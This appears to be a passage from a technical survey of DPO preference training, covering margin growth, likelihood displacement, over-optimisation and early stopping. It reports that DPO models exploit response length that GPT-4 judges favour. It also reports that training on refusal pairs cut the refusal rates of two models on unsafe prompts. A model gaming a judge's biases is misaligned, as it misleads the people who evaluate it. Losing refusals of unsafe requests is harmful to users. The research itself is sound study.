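Sasaki and Sato tracked these sums on 1,000 pairs. In two versions of GPT-2, the weight was spread almost evenly after one epoch, when the top 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of it. By epoch 1,000 their share had reached 40% in the smaller version and 44% in the larger. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the share rose from 12% after one epoch to 42% after two and 52% after three. It rose similarly in Mistral-7B-Instruct, ending at 44%.

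The jump in the larger models is too steep for the figures to be a running total. No weight can exceed 1, so the top tenth could reach 42% after two epochs only if the average weight during the first epoch were below 0.2, yet every pair starts at 0.5. The later figures may cover each epoch separately. If so, they would still show the gradient concentrating on a small share of the pairs, but not how much those pairs contributed to the whole run.

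In a separate run on 100 pairs, GPT-2 Medium's average difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses rose from 11.7 after one epoch to 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. Growth slowed from about 0.43 per epoch up to epoch 100 to 0.08 after that, but it was still faster than logarithmic. Logarithmic growth would add the same amount for every tenfold increase in epochs, but the difference rose by about 21 per tenfold increase up to epoch 100 and by 75 between epochs 100 and 1,000. The run therefore supports the prediction that the margin keeps growing, but not the predicted rate. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

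### Adam and the end of the learning-rate schedule

Most DPO runs use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, which changes both the direction and the speed of training.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in logistic regression Adam also approaches a maximum-margin solution, but with the size of the weights measured by the largest single weight instead of their overall length. Under this measure, changing many weights by the same amount counts no more than changing one, so the solution need not be sparse. The proof leaves out ε, a small constant added to Adam's divisor to avoid division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, included it and found that Adam first comes close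 to that solution and only much later moves towards the one that gradient descent approaches. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the number of steps before Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent grows as the square of log(1/ε), while the time for the solution to change noticeably grows as a power of 1/ε. PyTorch's default for ε is 10⁻⁸, so that change may never happen in practice.

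These two results assume that each step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, the solution depends on the dataset and can match that of gradient descent. DPO runs use batches of perhaps 64 or 128 pairs, which neither the full-dataset nor the one-example analysis covers.

Under gradient descent, the margin grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks along with σ(-m). Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which cancels much of this shrinkage. For a single pair with constant φ, the margin under Adam grows roughly in proportion to the sum of the learning rates until the gradients become comparable to ε. In the model of Fan and Szepesvári, that happens when the average weight has fallen to about ε, which corresponds to a margin of around 18 at the default setting. In a real run, noise from varying batches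 keeps the divisor larger, so Adam cancels less of the shrinkage. Logarithmic growth therefore can't be relied on to limit the margin in a DPO run that uses Adam.

The learning-rate schedule is a more dependable limit on the margin. Theorems about infinite training require the learning rates to sum to infinity. A typical DPO run uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to zero by a fixed final step. The sum is then roughly half the peak learning rate times the number of steps, so training stops at a finite margin even though the gradient is not zero. Im and Li designed their theory for this situation. Their guarantee covers the period in which training margins rise to between 0.03 and 1.1, where the gradient weights are still at least 0.25 and growth is nearly linear.

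Measurements by Qu and colleagues suggest that a single epoch ends in about this range. In their run at β = 0.01, with AdamW and a cosine schedule, they recorded σ(m)σ(-m) at the average margin of each batch. This product is 0.25 at a margin of zero, and it averaged 0.237 from step 84 to the end, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.46. By the growth equation for one pair, reaching that margin takes only about one unit of Kt, compared with 408 for a margin of 6. Individual pairs may have had much larger margins, since the figure comes from batch averages.

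The model had moved far from the reference even though the margin was small. At β = 0.01, a margin of 0.46 is a log-ratio gap of 46, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 10²⁰. Qu and colleagues let the gap grow further by lowering β during training whenever the average margin exceeds a target of about 0.4, which keeps the gradient weights high. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.2% to 22.7%, so within one epoch, in this setting, the weakening gradient was a bigger problem for the model than the growing gap.

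## Where the probability goes as the loss falls

The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall without the chosen response's probability rising towards one. The pair in the earlier worked example, which started at log-probabilities of -100 and -110, has the same loss whether it ends at -90 and -130 or at -105 and -145. In the second case, the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before training.

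A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the chosen response in this pair can add at most 100 to the gap, and only if the model ends up writing that exact response every time. The rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, so in a long enough run the margin can keep growing only if that log-probability keeps falling.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In their example, β is 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the preference label's target probability is 10/11 instead of 1. The loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, both far below the reference values. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, but that gives a ratio of 5.) Asadi and colleagues add that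 stopping a normal DPO run early leaves the individual probabilities just as unconstrained.

### Many models fit the same labels

Fisch and colleagues proved that every margin goes to infinity. Under the same assumptions, they also showed that a model reaches the lower limit of the loss if and only if the probability of every rejected response has gone to zero while that of every chosen response is still above zero. The chosen responses could together have 99% of the probability or a billionth of it. The rest can go to any response that no annotator rejected, including responses that appear nowhere in the dataset. Overfitting usually makes a model reproduce its training examples too closely, but this model might almost never write anything like the chosen responses it trained on.

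*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the number of preference pairs with the number of possible responses. Each pair can be written as a row of numbers with one column for every possible response to every prompt. The row has +1 in the column of the chosen response, -1 in that of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the changes in log-probability gives the pair's log-ratio gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, but perhaps only 170,000 rows, so the rows leave almost every direction of change unconstrained. A model could halve the probability of both responses in a pair and move that probability to a response outside the dataset without changing the loss.

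Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a restraint hidden in the loss. For one pair, the loss splits into two parts:

log(1 + e^(-m)) = -m/2 + log(e^(m/2) + e^(-m/2))

The first part of the loss pushes the margin m up at a constant rate. The second part is lowest at m = 0, so it pulls the margin back, but always too weakly to stop it growing. The second part does not depend on which response won, so in principle it could be computed on every pair of possible responses, labelled or not. It would then be lowest only if the model matched the reference model everywhere. DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, so it restrains their margins but does not constrain any other responses.

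Guo and colleagues also suggest why the drift tends to be downwards. Pre-training and fine-tuning have given both responses far higher log-probabilities than meaningless text would have. Training on other data can lower them, and once the margin is large, the gradient is too weak to restore them.

None of this shows that training will choose a bad solution, only that the loss permits one. In the simplest case, it chooses a good one. Suppose that a model has one adjustable score per response, as in the three-response experiment of Azar and colleagues, and trains on a single pair. A small gradient step raises the chosen response's score by some amount δ and lowers the rejected one's by δ. After the softmax, the log-probability of the chosen response has changed by

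δ × (1 - π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))

This is always positive, and with enough steps the chosen response's probability approaches one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a related rule for the underlying preferences, in which a step makes a response more likely if that response wins more often than the model currently predicts.

So the common picture is right for a model whose responses have separate scores. But in a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that favours one response also changes the probabilities of others.

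### A model with two tokens

Fisch and colleagues show the effect of sharing in a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, so order doesn't matter. Suppose the model has two tokens, a and b, which start equally likely. The chosen response is "aab" and the rejected one is "abb". Both contain an a and a b, which cancel in the log-ratio gap and leave one a against one b. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds of a against b, and the loss can fall only if those odds rise.

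| Odds of a against b | Log-ratio gap | Loss at β = 0.1 | "aab" (chosen) | "abb" (rejected) | "aaa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.659 | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.296 |
| 7.4 to 1 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.683 |
| 55 to 1 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.947 |

The chosen string's probability rises at first, peaks at 0.148 and then falls towards zero. Most of the probability goes to "aaa", which no annotator has seen. The chosen string starts to lose probability at a margin of 0.07, when the loss has dropped only from 0.693 to 0.659, so in this model, stopping before the margin gets large would not prevent the damage.

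Two propositions by Fisch and colleagues generalise the example to any single pair of responses of equal length, starting from equally likely tokens. They use a response ŷ that repeats the token whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. Here ŷ is "aaa". By Proposition 2, gradient descent never raises an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. This bound equals the chosen response's probability divided by that of ŷ. In the table, it falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.135 and 0.018. The chosen response's probability can still rise for a while below the bound, as it did for "aab".

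Proposition 3 describes how quickly ŷ pulls ahead. Its proof shows that after t steps

log π(y_w) - log π(ŷ) = τ(t) × k

where τ(t) never decreases and k is zero or negative. In the example k is -2 and τ(t) is half the log-ratio gap.

Proposition 2 also states that the bound falls strictly whenever the two responses differ in the counts of more than one token. This is slightly too strong. If the chosen response is "aaa" and the rejected one is "bbb", the chosen response is itself ŷ, so the bound stays at 1 and the chosen response's probability rises towards one. The chosen response loses probability only if it contains tokens other than those that best distinguish it from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues therefore expect the loss to be greatest for similar pairs, and note that one stopping time for a whole dataset can be too late for similar pairs and too early for distinct ones.

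Unlike the bag-of-words model, a real language model conditions each token on the ones before it, so it could make the token *a* more likely in second place without making it more likely in third place. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models do this.

### Small networks trained on a few preferences

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* includes a task small enough to track the probability of every sequence. A model makes three choices in a row with three options each, which gives a tree with 27 paths. The researchers fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three of the paths and then trained it on one preference between two of them. They compared DPO with two losses that have a stopping point. IPO is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, and SLiC is flat once the margin reaches 1. They tried each loss at β values of 0.01, 0.1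 and 0.5.

In the tree experiment, all three losses moved substantial probability to unseen paths, most of it to just a few of them. With DPO, the chosen path kept a large share in one run, but three repeats of the same experiment divided the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions. With IPO and SLiC, the two paths in the preference pair could also lose much of their probability. Since those losses have a finite target, an unbounded margin cannot be the only cause of the shift.

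Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, used a different toy problem, with four prompts, ten responses and a three-layer network. Two of the responses never appeared in the preference data, and the other eight each started with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses became more likely early in training, but later lost probability along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern, in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then falls, while the rejected one's falls throughout.

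Yan and colleagues explain the decline through the gradient. They differentiate the loss with respect to each probability and find that the slope for the rejected response is π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. This ratio goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so they conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar point about the shape of the logarithm.

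The ratio is correct, but it depends on taking slopes with respect to the two probabilities, which training does not adjust directly. With respect to log-probabilities, the two slopes have opposite signs and the same size, βσ(-m), which shrinks as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, where they find the two gradients balanced, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards. DPO's gradients are also balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. Yan and colleagues also give a better explanation, which is that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

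### Likelihood displacement in language models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the fall in real language models and named it **likelihood displacement**. They say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report likelihood displacement.

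In their simplest test, Razin and colleagues used one-token answers and prompts from a dataset of statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, start → lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
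|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. The size of the drop is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's probability for "Yes" fell almost to zero, but most of it moved to other spellings of the same answer. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", much of the probability moved to "Yes", the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO in place of DPO.

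To explain this, they look at how a model scores tokens. The model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for each token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's score. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each list has two entries, one for negation and one for being a direct answer. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, -1) and "Yes" is (-3, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), because the shared negation cancels. Moving the hidden state by a small multiple s of this difference raises the score of "No" by 2s and lowers that of "Never" by 2s, as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 4s. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which directly raises the score of "No". Displacement occurs when the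 effect through the hidden state is stronger than this direct effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with their CHES score. To compute it, they add up the hidden states along each response, multiply the two sums together in the same way, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. In groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. Chosen responses do seem to lose the most probability in similar pairs, as in the bag-of-words model, but the relevant similarity is in the model's internal representation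 rather than the wording.

In their most worrying experiment, they took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt in an unsafe set. A judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

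For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models had trained mostly on choices between refusals. Razin and colleagues then trained on a different set of answers to the same kind of prompts, written by a wide range of models and labelled by people. The chosen responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the drop. The DPO loss has no finite minimum on any of these datasets, so the lack of a minimum alone does not explain why only some of them caused harm.

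### Does a falling chosen probability do harm?

Some fall in the chosen response's probability is normal, according to *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024). Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average implicit reward is

average of β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = -β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

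A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the model changes. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and training shifts them to 80% and 20%. Their log-probabilities change by +0.47 and -0.92, which averages to -0.22. Any model that improves on its reference has to lower the probability of some response that the reference could generate.

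The paper's test of this used Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and a dataset of Reddit summaries. When DPO followed fine-tuning, it lowered the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries. Without fine-tuning first, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the average for the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

This reply explains only part of the fall. The formula holds for fresh samples from the reference model, but DPO trains on particular responses, whose probabilities could rise even as the average over fresh samples falls. Fine-tuning also cannot be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues observed displacement in single-prompt runs on base models that had not first been fine-tuned. According to the paper itself, this choice of reference model makes DPO favour extrapolated responses over all the data, which could cause overfitting.

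*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether text gets worse as these likelihoods fall. For Pythia models of three sizes, it compared win rates on summaries with the average implicit reward of held-out chosen responses. As that reward became more negative, the win rate rose and then dropped. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. However, their data cannot separate the fall from the model's overall movement away from the reference model, because by the formula above, the reward of the chosen responses roughly measures that distance. Win rates also followed much the same curve against the usual KL divergence.

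Yan and colleagues tried to link the fall to performance by varying the source of the training responses. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In one setting, the model being trained generated eight solutions, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. In another, the chosen solution came from the original dataset and the rejected one from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. The rejected responses' log-probability fell most slowly when the model trained on its own solutions. In that setting, the smaller model's share of test answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%, but it fell to 26.8% when both solutions came from elsewhere.

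The larger model's results are weaker support. It improved from 44.5% to 47.5% on its own solutions, but also to 46.6% on the outside ones. The solutions also differed in quality and style between settings, so even the smaller model's result does not isolate the effect of falling probabilities.

The refusal experiment is the clearest case of harm, because training raised the probability of responses it was meant to discourage. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be harmless in much general instruction-following, where DPO has often improved models and many answers to a prompt can be equally good.

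## Controlled experiments within a single pass through the data

DPO usually improves a model's responses at first. To find out when the improvement stops, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and have a judge compare their responses. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported such comparisons for dozens of training runs. In many runs, quality peaked about a quarter of the way through the data.

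### Summaries from three sizes of model

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same summarisation task to produce the reference model, then ran preference training for exactly one epoch. Each step used 128 pairs, so a full run took about 720 steps. Besides DPO, they tried IPO and SLiC, the two losses from the tree experiment that have a stopping point. The three losses, three model sizes and seven values of β gave 63 combinations.

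To evaluate each model, they had it summarise 256 held-out posts and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each summary with the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because AI judges tend to favour one position. They also measured the KL divergence between each model and its reference at four evenly spaced checkpoints during the epoch and at the end of training.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The models moved furthest from the reference at small values of β. Most of those runs had their best win rate after about 25% of the data (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps), then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The learning rate was warming up for the first 150 steps, so these models peaked after only about 30 steps at the full learning rate. The timing is approximate because there were so few checkpoints.

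Smaller models declined sooner. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model performed worse than the larger ones, moved much further from its reference model and showed signs of decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less.

IPO models stayed closer to the reference than DPO models at the same β and were less prone to decline. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. SLiC models behaved much like DPO models, even though the SLiC loss is flat once a pair's margin reaches 1, probably because few pairs reached that margin at small β. In the Llama run of Qu and colleagues at β = 0.01, the average margin was only about 0.46 for most of an epoch. If the Pythia models were similar, most pairs were still on the sloping part of the SLiC loss when quality began to fall.

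### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues had already fitted a curve to over-optimisation in RLHF. The DPO researchers used the same curve, with the win rate in place of the gold reward model's score:

R(d) = d(a - b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. R is zero when the model is identical to the reference, so it is easiest to read R as the gain in quality over the reference. The slope of the curve is a - b - b log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b - 1), where the gain is largest. At k times that distance, the gain is k(1 - log k) times its maximum.

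| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping slightly early or late makes little difference. Past that region, quality falls increasingly fast, and at 2.72 times the best distance the whole gain is lost.

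The typical error of this fit was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore show a hump and give some reason to measure distance by the square root, but they are not evidence for this formula over other humped curves. A developer also cannot use the formula to predict where the peak will be, because a and b have to be estimated from runs that have already passed it.

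### Decline without repetition

In a single epoch, the model trains on each preference pair once, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot cause this decline. Extra training steps aren't needed to produce it either. At each model size, the final models had all trained on the same 92,000 pairs for the same number of steps, but they differed in β and so in how far they had moved from the reference model. Across these models, response quality still rose and then fell as that distance grew. Drift from the reference model is therefore enough to make responses worse.

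The text was not entirely new to the models, because the dataset has several summaries for some posts and the earlier fine-tuning used the same source. A model might also store something from a pair it has seen only once. But nothing in these runs rewarded it for recalling a particular label later.

The decline also began while margins were probably still small. At the margin of 0.46 in Qu and colleagues' run, the gradient weight is 0.39, more than three quarters of its initial 0.5. A loss with its minimum at a margin of 3, for example, would also have kept pushing the margin up throughout. A finite minimum prevents the decline only if training reaches it before quality peaks.

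For the same reason, one common explanation of the decline fits long runs better than short ones. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common among methods like DPO and reports that the developers of TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model during training, attribute the decline to the loss of curvature at large margins. The curvature of the DPO loss is the product σ(m)σ(-m) that Qu and colleagues recorded, and it was only about 5% below its starting value for most of their epoch.

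*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a different explanation, based on errors about tokens that the training data does not cover. In DPO's exact solution, the trained model's probability for each next token is proportional to the reference probability times e^(score/β), where the score combines the token's implied reward and the value of what can follow it. Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely under the reference model. Nine have a score of 0, while the tenth, which never appeared in the data at this point, has a mistaken score of 1. The trained model writes the overrated token 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The mistake also raises the value of every earlier token that leads to this point. This would explain why runs with a small β decline sooner, although the language-model experiments did not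 test it separately.

### Repeating the experiment with a consistent judge

In the Pythia experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so the models might have kept improving by the annotators' standards while GPT-4 rated them lower. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) removed this possibility by using a single gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the models' summaries. Its experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same Reddit task with three random seeds.

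At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The runs lasted two epochs, so the peak came within the first epoch even if those percentages refer to the whole run. Neither adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss nor penalising length prevented the decline. χPO, a variant that penalises movement away from the reference model more strongly, avoided it.

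Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the same restraint that Guo and colleagues identified in the DPO loss. When the log-ratio gap h is small, this restraint is approximately β²h²/8 plus a constant. If the responses are sampled from the current model, the average gradient of this term is proportional to that of a KL penalty. But DPO's responses were collected before training. As the model moves away from the reference model, the term still restrains responses that the reference model tended to write, but not the new ones that the trained model writes.

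Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. To compute it, they divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, multiply the two ratios, and cap the result. Pairs that the model has become unlikely to write therefore contribute little to the loss. At β = 0.01, IS-DPO models stopped moving at a distance d of about 5.5, and their win rate did not decline. Because the training pairs were the same, this is good evidence that drift causes the damage. The evidence that the weighting itself helps is weaker. The weights shrink for most pairs as training goes on, so the method works partly by stopping early, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

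An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows a similar rise and decline, with both DPO and SLiC, for Gemma2-2B trained on Anthropic's dialogues instead of summaries.

### Loss and accuracy do not predict quality

In the Pythia experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to when to stop training, because it didn't reliably track the quality of the responses. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no visible relationship among models of the same size. Loss on held-out pairs was no better a guide.

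Part of the problem with the loss is that it depends on β as well as on the model. With the same model, a log-ratio gap of 20 gives a loss of 0.598 at β = 0.01 and 0.127 at β = 0.1. Differences in loss between runs with different values of β are therefore partly due to β itself. Accuracy does not have this problem, since β never changes the sign of a margin, but accuracy still failed to predict the win rate.

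In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five newer models (Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters) at many combinations of β and learning rate, and scored each run on four chat benchmarks and seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They then checked how well a developer would do by choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss. On a scale where 0 is the best run at a given model size and 1 is the worst, the chosen run scored 0.62 on average for chat and 0.50 for the other tests. At the smallest size, it was the worst run for chat.

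Across all sizes, the rank correlation between a low loss and a good overall score was 0.14. Mahadik and colleagues also compared runs with the same β, which removes the problem described above. The correlation then ranged from -0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model and β, so a lower loss sometimes went with a better model and sometimes with a worse one.

A small example in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows how this can happen without noise. One model gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 7% and 33%, and a second gives them 56%, 43% and 1%. The first model has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but its win rate over the initial model is slightly lower (69% against 70%) and it has moved further from that model. Loss and win rate can disagree because the DPO loss depends only on the probability ratios within labelled pairs, while the win rate depends on the whole distribution.

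The same problem appears in agents that call software tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks. One configuration overfitted and its banking score collapsed to 0.01. Another lost abilities the model previously had in airline and retail tasks. Across the 16, whether the chosen responses had a positive implicit reward was more useful for choosing a checkpoint than either the margin or accuracy.

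That advice seems to conflict with the Pythia results, where models improved while the probability of the chosen responses fell somewhat, perhaps because the tasks differ. A post has many good summaries, so a model can move probability from one to another without harm, but an agent that has to cancel a booking may have only one correct tool call.

### Longer answers that are not better

Length is the best-documented example of something a model can learn from preference pairs without getting better. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. Annotators only slightly preferred longer responses. The chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens in the dialogues and 37.9 in the summaries, compared with 75.7 and 35.2 for the rejected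 ones. Yet the DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β led to longer responses.

On the dialogues at β = 0.1, the model's answers were nearly twice as long as the reference model's within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked in that period. Over the rest of a two-epoch run, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not improve.

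Park and colleagues measured how closely the implicit reward followed response length. They found little or no relationship on responses from the dataset, but on responses that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation. The models had learned a preference for length that showed up mainly in text longer than was typical of the training data, so held-out pairs would not have revealed it.

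To correct it, Park and colleagues subtract α times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective, where α is a small positive constant. Working through the derivation of DPO again, this changes the loss on a pair to

-log σ(m + α(|y_w| - |y_l|))

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a credit of 0.5, which lowers its initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The correction only shifts each margin by a constant, so the loss still has no finite minimum.

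On the dialogues, the correction seemed to remove the early peak. The corrected model's win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended above that of standard DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues concluded that DPO probably peaks early because it exploits length and GPT-4 is biased towards longer answers.

The later Pythia experiments do not support that conclusion as a general explanation. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, with and without the length correction, over a range of β values. Performance rose and then declined in both cases. The corrected models had higher length-adjusted win rates, but they did worse than standard DPO at small β, and the researchers suggest that the correction might even worsen the decline.

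The two results are compatible if the correction delays the decline instead of preventing it. Park and colleagues followed the dialogue runs at a single β, and their corrected model had moved less than half as far in KL divergence as the uncorrected one, so it may not have moved far enough to reach its own peak. Length also varies more in the dialogues (standard deviation about 74 tokens) than in the summaries (about 14), so there was more to gain from correcting for it.

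*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features such as length. Later variants of DPO have had some success in reducing this reliance. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance than DPO, with responses 10% to 40% shorter.

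### How far the results carry over

Most of the results from the Pythia experiments come from a single task, and even the largest model is small and weak by current standards. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about three percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. The overall hump is more reliable, because it appears across many runs and Nguyen and colleagues reproduced it.

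Using an AI judge is a less serious weakness than it looks, at least for comparing runs. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same chat responses with two different judge models. The judges' rankings of nine DPO configurations had correlations of 0.90 or more for every model from 1.7 billion parameters up, but -0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Two judges could share a bias, most obviously toward long answers. But since DPO makes answers longer, that bias would tend to hide a decline in quality rather than create the appearance of one.

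Results can still depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested DPO with and without a length correction on Anthropic's dialogues. When a reward model was the judge, the length-corrected version did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 82% for standard DPO. When GPT-4 was the judge, the length-corrected version did much worse, at 58% compared with 71%.

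The link between a small β and an early decline is weaker in newer models. In the main experiment by Mahadik and colleagues, β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, gave the best average across all benchmarks at every model size. Qu and colleagues also got their best results at 0.01. The Pythia runs all used the same learning rate, so a smaller β always moved the model further from the reference model. Developers who tune β and the learning rate together can use a small β without moving the model too far.

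Good settings do not transfer reliably between datasets, however. When Mahadik and colleagues switched from the preference data for Olmo 3 to UltraFeedback, the settings that had been best for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine they compared. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst runs were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons. The best run gained 176 points over the reference model, which implies that the worst ended about 119 points below it. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

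Developers of recent models tune the amount of training within a single epoch. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one epoch of DPO, with a search over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because the team found that early stopping was important for good results. They chose among the resulting models by comparing benchmark scores and reading responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes training until the loss converges, then returning to the best-performing checkpoint just before convergence to limit over-optimisation.

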